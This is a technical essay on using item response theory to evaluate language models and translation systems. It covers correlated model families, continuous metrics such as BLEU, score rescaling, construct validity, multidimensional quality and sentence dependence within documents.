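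Correlation within model families can greatly reduce the information in a sample. If 100 models belong to ten families of ten, and their deviations from an item's curve correlate at 0.3 within families, they carry about as much information about that item's average as 27 independent models (100/(1 + 9 × 0.3)). Treating all 100 as independent makes the standard errors about half as large as they should be. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that their standard errors also assume independent models. Land and Bikel selected their models so that no two had right-or-wrong answers correlating at 0.8 or more, which excludes near-copies but can leave less closely related models in the sample.

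The distribution of abilities matters because some estimation methods assume it is normal. The abilities in *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent benchmark results, had a skewness of −0.98 (a normal distribution has 0), reflecting a long tail of weak models. Zhou and colleagues deliberately combined eight strong models with four weaker ones. If all the strong models solve an item and all the weak ones fail it, its difficulty could lie almost anywhere between the two groups' abilities. Estimating it more precisely would take models of intermediate ability rather than another strong model.

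Difficulty can remain undetermined even with data from thousands of models. The joint MMLU fit gave 3,697 of the 14,042 questions a discrimination of zero. For these questions, the expected score is the same at every ability, so there is no single ability at which it equals one half. When discrimination is close to zero, a small change in the data can change the estimated difficulty greatly. The problem was worst in mathematics, where 121 of 270 high-school questions had zero discrimination, compared with 5 of 193 in government and politics.

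### What text metrics would require

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice data. Global MMLU and the joined MMLU records are multiple-choice, and models chose among given answers or responses in all of Land and Bikel's items. MGSM and SWE-bench Verified require models to write solutions, but a grader marks each one only as right or wrong. None of these studies tested whether difficulty holds when the text is scored with BLEU, ROUGE, COMET or a judge's rating.

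Takayama and Shimizu exclude scores for generated text from their framework. Their loss function would work with a metric such as BLEU, but the expected score would also have to follow the assumed curve, which rises to 1.

Suppose an item's expected BLEU score instead levels off at 0.5, because good translations often differ from the reference:

expected score = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−θ))

Systems at θ = −1 and θ = 0 have expected scores of 0.13 and 0.25, and a two-parameter curve through these points has a difficulty of 1.4. Systems at θ = 1 and θ = 2 have expected scores of 0.37 and 0.44, and the curve through those points has a difficulty of 2.8. Calibrating the same item on weak systems and on strong ones therefore gives very different difficulties. Adding a ceiling, as Zouhar, Cui and Sachan did, would solve this particular problem if there were enough systems to estimate the ceiling.

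The scores would also have to mean the same thing for every system. Combining BLEU scores from one leaderboard with COMET scores from another would violate the common-mean assumption far more than combining probabilities with right-or-wrong answers did. Even with a single metric, the leaderboards would need the same references and software settings. With an LLM judge, they would need the same judge and prompt, since a change in the judge's severity would look like a change in the systems' ability.

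Standard errors would also have to account for the dependence between sentences from the same document. Takayama and Shimizu's method could do this by treating each document as one unit when estimating the uncertainty of an ability, but a test with few documents would then have few independent units.

The closest evidence on translation is discouraging. Proietti and colleagues found that the difficulties of the same texts agreed only weakly between translation systems, partly because the ratings were noisy. To test invariance directly, researchers could have the same systems translate one set of texts into several languages, calibrate each language separately, and look for texts whose difficulty shifts relative to a set of anchors. They could then repeat the calibration with a second set of reference translations to see how much of an item's difficulty comes from one translator's wording.

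## What ability and difficulty mean when the score is continuous

Every item response model for continuous scores describes how the typical score on an item rises with ability. The models differ mainly in how scores are distributed around that typical score. The choice of distribution affects whether a model can use scores of exactly zero or one, and how easily an adaptive test can compute information.

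| Model | Distribution of a score | Exact 0 and 1 | Parameters per item | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then two-parameter model | Pass or fail | No problem | 2, plus a shared threshold | Easy: a²P(1 − P) |
| Logit-normal, as in LEGO-IRT | Normal after taking logits | Need adjusting first | 3 | Easy: a²/σ², the same at every ability |
| β³-IRT | Beta, with no separate control of spread | Need adjusting first | 2 | Hard: trigamma functions |
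| Beta with a precision parameter | Beta | Need adjusting first | 3 | Hard: trigamma functions |
| Zero-and-one-inflated beta | Beta between the ends | Have their own probabilities | 5 | Hardest: the ends add further terms |
| Normal with variance kμ(1 − μ) | Normal | No problem | 1, plus a shared k | Easy: mainly μ(1 − μ)/k |
| Fractional quasi-likelihood | None, only a mean | No problem | 2 | No formula without a variance, so standard errors come from the residuals |

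For sentence-level BLEU, which often equals 0, the last two models are the simplest that keep the full score. The number of parameters also matters, because many benchmarks have only a few dozen respondents. The ceiling that Zouhar, Cui and Sachan used changes the curve rather than the scatter, so an analyst could include it in most of these models by adding one parameter per item.

The models also define difficulty at different points on the curve, so the same item can have different difficulties for the same systems. Suppose an item's expected score is 0.6 / (1 + exp(−θ)). Its difficulty is 0 in a model with a ceiling and 1.61 in a model without one, where the expected score is one half. With a pass mark of 0.2 and symmetric noise, its difficulty is −0.69, where the chance of passing is one half.

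### Difficulty depends on how scores are scaled

Suppose three systems score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one item and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on another. The averages are 0.3 and 0.7, so the formula b = log((1 − p)/p), where p is the average score, gives difficulties of 0.85 and −0.85. If we rescale each item's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, both items have the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and both difficulties are 0.

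The formula comes from *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, where Balkır and colleagues describe stretching each item separately for only one of their five datasets, BioLaySumm. They also rescale just before taking the logit, but that step need not treat each item separately. If it stretches the item averages across a whole dataset, so that the lowest moves from 0.3 to 0.01 and the highest from 0.7 to 0.99, those two items have difficulties of 4.60 and −4.60.

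Stretching each item's scores separately can even reverse the items' order of difficulty. If three systems score 0.10, 0.19 and 0.20 on one item and 0.80, 0.81 and 0.90 on another, the raw difficulties are 1.63 and −1.63. After stretching, they are −0.55 and 0.55. Difficulty now depends on where the average score falls between the worst and the best, so the first item counts as easier because two of the three systems score close to the best.

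Stretched difficulty also depends more on extreme systems than raw difficulty does. Suppose a fourth system scores 0.8 on the item where the others scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The raw difficulty falls from 0.85 to 0.30, as expected, because the new score raises the average. The stretched difficulty rises from 0 to 0.51, because the other three systems look worse by comparison.

Stanford AIMS Lab's general rule is that a numerical statement is meaningful only if it stays true under every rescaling that the type of scale allows. If only the order of a metric's scores is meaningful, squaring them is allowed, but it can change which item has the lower average and so counts as harder. Suppose two systems both score 0.5 on one item, and score 0.1 and 0.8 on another. The second item is harder before squaring, with an average of 0.45 against 0.5, but the first is harder afterward, with 0.25 against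 0.325. Right-or-wrong scores avoid this problem because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

The logit scale is not necessarily the correct one for ability and difficulty. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a continuous score called TVD-MI, which compares models' responses with each other rather than with correct answers. The paper reports that ability and difficulty combine additively in these scores without a logistic curve.

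An evaluator can test whether any common rescaling would make scores additive, meaning that they depend only on ability minus difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes one such test, double cancellation, for success probabilities. The same logic applies to average continuous scores, such as these invented ones:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
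| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The systems rank in the same order on every item, and the items rank in the same order for every system. A's score on item 2 is higher than B's on item 1, so A's ability minus the difficulty of item 2 must exceed B's ability minus the difficulty of item 1. Likewise, B's score on item 3 is higher than C's on item 2. Adding the two inequalities cancels B's ability and the difficulty of item 2, so A should score higher on item 3 than C does on item 1. But A scores 0.50 and C scores 0.55, so no common rescaling makes these scores additive.

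A model with a separate discrimination for each item might still fit. The test also assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same on every item, which is doubtful for BLEU.

### What makes a text item difficult

A high estimated difficulty means that scores on an item tend to be low, whatever the reason. The source text may be hard to translate or summarize, but scores can also be low because good answers rarely resemble the reference, the input is long, or the judge is strict.

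Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty as the quality score of its translation by a particular translator into a particular language, with lower scores meaning harder texts. In an item response model, by contrast, each item has the same difficulty for every system. Proietti and colleagues say that difficulty should ideally be a property of the source text alone, but they use translation quality as a working substitute because they want to find texts that challenge current systems.

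Some texts do seem hard in themselves. One of the English texts that their predictor rated hardest is a newspaper item about someone who refuses to use a supermarket's "12 items or less" lane because the sign should say "fewer". Many languages use the same word for "less" and "fewer", so the translator has to explain the joke or rebuild it. The predictor rated the single word "Washington" as one of the easiest texts.

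A text's difficulty also depends on the target language. The oracle based on human ratings reached a correlation of 0.301 with a separate difficulty for each target language, compared with 0.224 with a single difficulty per text. Texts that were hard for machines were not necessarily hard for people. Difficulties for a human translator correlated at 0.11 to 0.14 with those for four translation systems, somewhat less than the systems' difficulties correlated with each other.

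Simple features of the text correlate only weakly with difficulty. The correlation was 0.08 for sentence structure, 0.12 for length and −0.04 for word rarity, so texts with rarer words were not harder. The automatic predictors rely too much on length. Their predictions correlated with it at 0.61 to 0.66 in absolute value, compared with 0.22 for the oracle.

The effect of a document's length on its expected score also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a system translates each sentence correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the score is the share of correct sentences, the expected score is 0.9 for a document of any length. If a document scores 1 when every sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, the expected score for a ten-sentence document is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

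The reference can make an easy sentence look hard to translate. Suppose a system translates a sentence as "the match has been postponed until tomorrow because of the storm", and the reference is "because of the storm the game has been put off until tomorrow". The translation is correct, but its BLEU score is 0.30. Nine of its eleven words appear in the reference, along with five of its ten word pairs, two of its nine three-word sequences and one of its eight four-word sequences. BLEU also applies a small penalty because the translation is one word shorter than the reference.

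If the reference had been "the game has been postponed until tomorrow because of the storm", the same output would have scored 0.81. If every system produced this output, the item's difficulty would be 0.86 with the first reference and −1.43 with the second. The 2.3-logit gap comes entirely from the human translator's wording.

A stricter judge also makes items look more difficult. If a single judge rates every output, the judge's severity can't be separated from the difficulty of the items. A uniform increase in severity doesn't change the order of the items, but judges can be stricter with some kinds of text. For example, a judge that gives informal language lower scores would make dialogue look harder to translate than news.

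To separate these causes, an evaluator has to vary one at a time, for example by scoring the same outputs against two references or with two judges. Explanatory item response models can then use the results. They treat an item's difficulty as a sum of effects, such as

b = w₀ + w₁ × length + w₂ × idioms + w₃ × severity

and estimate the weights w. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, trace the idea of predicting difficulty from an item's features to the psychologist Susan Embretson. They cite a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for reading-comprehension questions, but describe such prediction as untested for open-ended generation. That is slightly too pessimistic about translation, where Proietti and colleagues have tested several predictors. However, the best of them reached a correlation of only 0.18.

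### Ability as a cause and as a summary

The meaning of ability is also disputed. On a realist reading, ability is a property of the language model that causes its scores. On a predictive reading, it is a number that summarizes some scores and helps predict others. The equations are the same under both readings, so a good fit doesn't favor either.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) discusses the realist reading through the work of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab sets the same requirement in its textbook.

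Realists therefore need evidence about causes. One source is interpretability research, which looks for the parts of a neural network that produce a behavior. Freiesleben finds the results so far too fragmentary. Researchers have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition, and hardly any for broad capabilities such as reasoning.

Training a translation system further would provide another kind of evidence. Suppose the training raises the system's ability by 0.5. Under the two-parameter curve, the logit of its expected score should rise by 0.5 on an item with a = 1 and by 1 on an item with a = 2. If some items improve much more than this and others don't improve at all, the training has changed something narrower than a general ability. Even if all the items followed the prediction, the cause could be a general habit of writing like the references.

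Freiesleben also considers a weaker realism that equates a capability with behavior. This version lacks the causal claim that made the reading realist, because a system's good translations of news don't cause its good translations of novels.

The predictive reading instead requires accurate predictions for tasks and models that the analyst did not use to estimate the ability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues tested this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), using 65 language models and 109,564 right-or-wrong items from 163 tasks. Their statistical model has one general ability and several narrower ones. After an adaptive test of 16 items, it predicted a new language model's average score on 112 other tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points.

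Other language models had already been tested on those 112 tasks, so the researchers knew the item parameters in advance. The result shows that a model's ability carries over to tasks that are new to it, but not that anyone can predict performance on a task no model has tried. *JE-IRT* (2025), which presents another method for right-or-wrong answers, similarly warns that estimating a particular ability requires training data that involve it. Takayama and Shimizu limit the meaning of ability further, to performance in one benchmark domain under one evaluation protocol.

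A realist interpretation of ability can be wrong even when the ability estimate predicts scores well. Suppose a translation system was trained on texts by the agency that also writes a benchmark's reference translations. Its BLEU-based ability would be high and would correctly predict high BLEU scores on the agency's future tests. But other systems might translate just as well in different words. If the system lost its lead when another agency wrote the references, its apparent ability was partly familiarity with the first agency's style.

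This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. A common check is to compare the score with other measures. If an ability score reflects faithfulness to the source, it should correlate strongly with a separate measure of faithfulness (convergent validity) and less with measures of fluency (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that convergent and discriminant validity together justify using a capability to explain and predict what a language model can do.

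Freiesleben prefers this approach, which goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. For them, a trait gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other traits and with observable results. The approach requires a theory before the test, but not proof that the trait exists inside the model. One theory might be that translation ability rises with knowledge of both languages, carries over between subjects, and matters less for texts full of names and numbers. Confirming those relations would take more evidence than BLEU scores.

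Supporters and critics of psychometric evaluation agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In the roadmap, Truong and colleagues argue that school tests and AI benchmarks present the same statistical problem, a table of respondents and items with many missing entries. They also argue that AI evaluation lacks the validity theory psychologists have developed. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that about 22% of the benchmarks' publications did not define what the benchmark measured.

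Their most striking example is weaker than it looks, because removing faulty items can't explain the whole rise in accuracy. They report that removing the faulty 8.8% of items from GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among 11 models and raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 94.6%. Even if the model had failed every removed item, its accuracy could have risen only to 80.9/91.2, or 88.7%.

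Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to giving human tests to language models. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. A human test's item parameters are estimated from people and may not hold for language models. The trait may also be defined in ways that make sense only for people.

Sühr and colleagues point out that similar scores are weak evidence of a shared trait. People's average scores on a personality questionnaire tend to lie near the middle of the scale. A language model that gives the same answer to every question also ends up near the middle, because some questions are scored in reverse. According to Sühr and colleagues, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked how scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality related to performance on practical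 tasks, and concluded that the tests do not transfer to language models.

This objection doesn't rule out item response theory for language models. The studies of translation and summarization estimated their item parameters from AI systems, and Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for invariance. But the second half of the objection still applies, because calibrating the items on language models makes the sample more suitable without establishing that BLEU scores measure skill at translation or summarization. This matters little for predicting which system will score highest on similar texts, but much more when someone cites the ranking as proof that one system translates better.

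### One ability for several kinds of quality

A good summary is fluent, is faithful to the article and covers the main points. A single ability describes all three well only if systems that are better at one are also better at the others. Suppose systems' abilities at two of these follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If we pick two systems at random, the chance that each is better than the other at one of the two is arccos(r)/π. This is 33% when r = 0.5 and still 10% when r = 0.95.

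A single ability also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. A multidimensional model with the logit a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − β estimates the abilities separately but still adds them to predict a score. If the discriminations a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and β = 0, a summarizer with a fluency of 2 and a faithfulness of −2 has the same expected score as one with 0 for both. A reader who needs accurate medical summaries is unlikely to accept fluency in place of faithfulness, so an evaluator should report faithfulness separately.

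A one-dimensional model can fit well even when quality has several dimensions, because the metric may have combined them already. If a judge gives one overall mark, or BLEU reduces a summary to a count of shared words, the item response model receives only that number. A good fit shows that the metric is consistent, but not that fluency, faithfulness and coverage are one skill. Correlations between metrics don't show this either, since the metrics may all measure the same feature of the text.

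Separate human ratings are better evidence. SummEval has them, but only for 16 or 17 systems, which is a small number for estimating several abilities and their correlations. Studies of right-or-wrong items have had more data, and they give reason for caution about assuming a single ability. Krumdick and colleagues predicted new tasks better with several abilities than with one, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct abilities within planning alone. Summary quality could well involve at least as many.

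### Sentences from the same document

Sentences from the same document can share a hard topic without violating local independence. If a legal contract is hard for every system, all its sentences get high difficulties. Local independence is violated when a particular system does unusually well or badly throughout the document, for example because it misunderstands who is speaking.

An analyst can look for this in the residuals. If a system's residuals are independent, those from the same document should be no more alike than those from different documents. Suppose instead that they correlate at ρ within documents of m sentences each. As with related models, the scores then carry about as much information as

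number of sentences / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent scores. The WMT20 texts that Liao and colleagues probably used contain 1,418 paragraphs from 130 news stories. With ρ = 0.1, they would be worth about 710 independent items, and with ρ = 0.3 about 360. In the second case, the usual standard error would be only half as large as it should be.

Some evidence suggests that selecting whole documents instead of single items makes system rankings less accurate. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, randomly selecting single items gave a soft pairwise accuracy of 91.6%, while randomly selecting whole documents gave 87.2% over the same range of budgets. Every system translated the same texts, so a document's shared difficulty should largely cancel out in comparisons between systems. The drop therefore suggests that systems have strengths and weaknesses on particular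 documents, though some of it may arise because whole documents divide less neatly into a fixed budget.

One remedy is to treat each document as a single item and average its sentence scores. This gives more honest standard errors but leaves fewer items and hides which sentences caused trouble. Another is to keep the sentences separate and add a term u for each combination of system and document:

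logit of the expected score = a(θ + u − b)

Sentences from one document then share a value of u, so the model no longer treats a repeated mistake as new evidence about θ. Estimating u requires several sentences per document, and estimating θ well still requires many documents. An adaptive test should therefore draw its items from different documents, even when the most informative remaining sentence is in a document it has already used.
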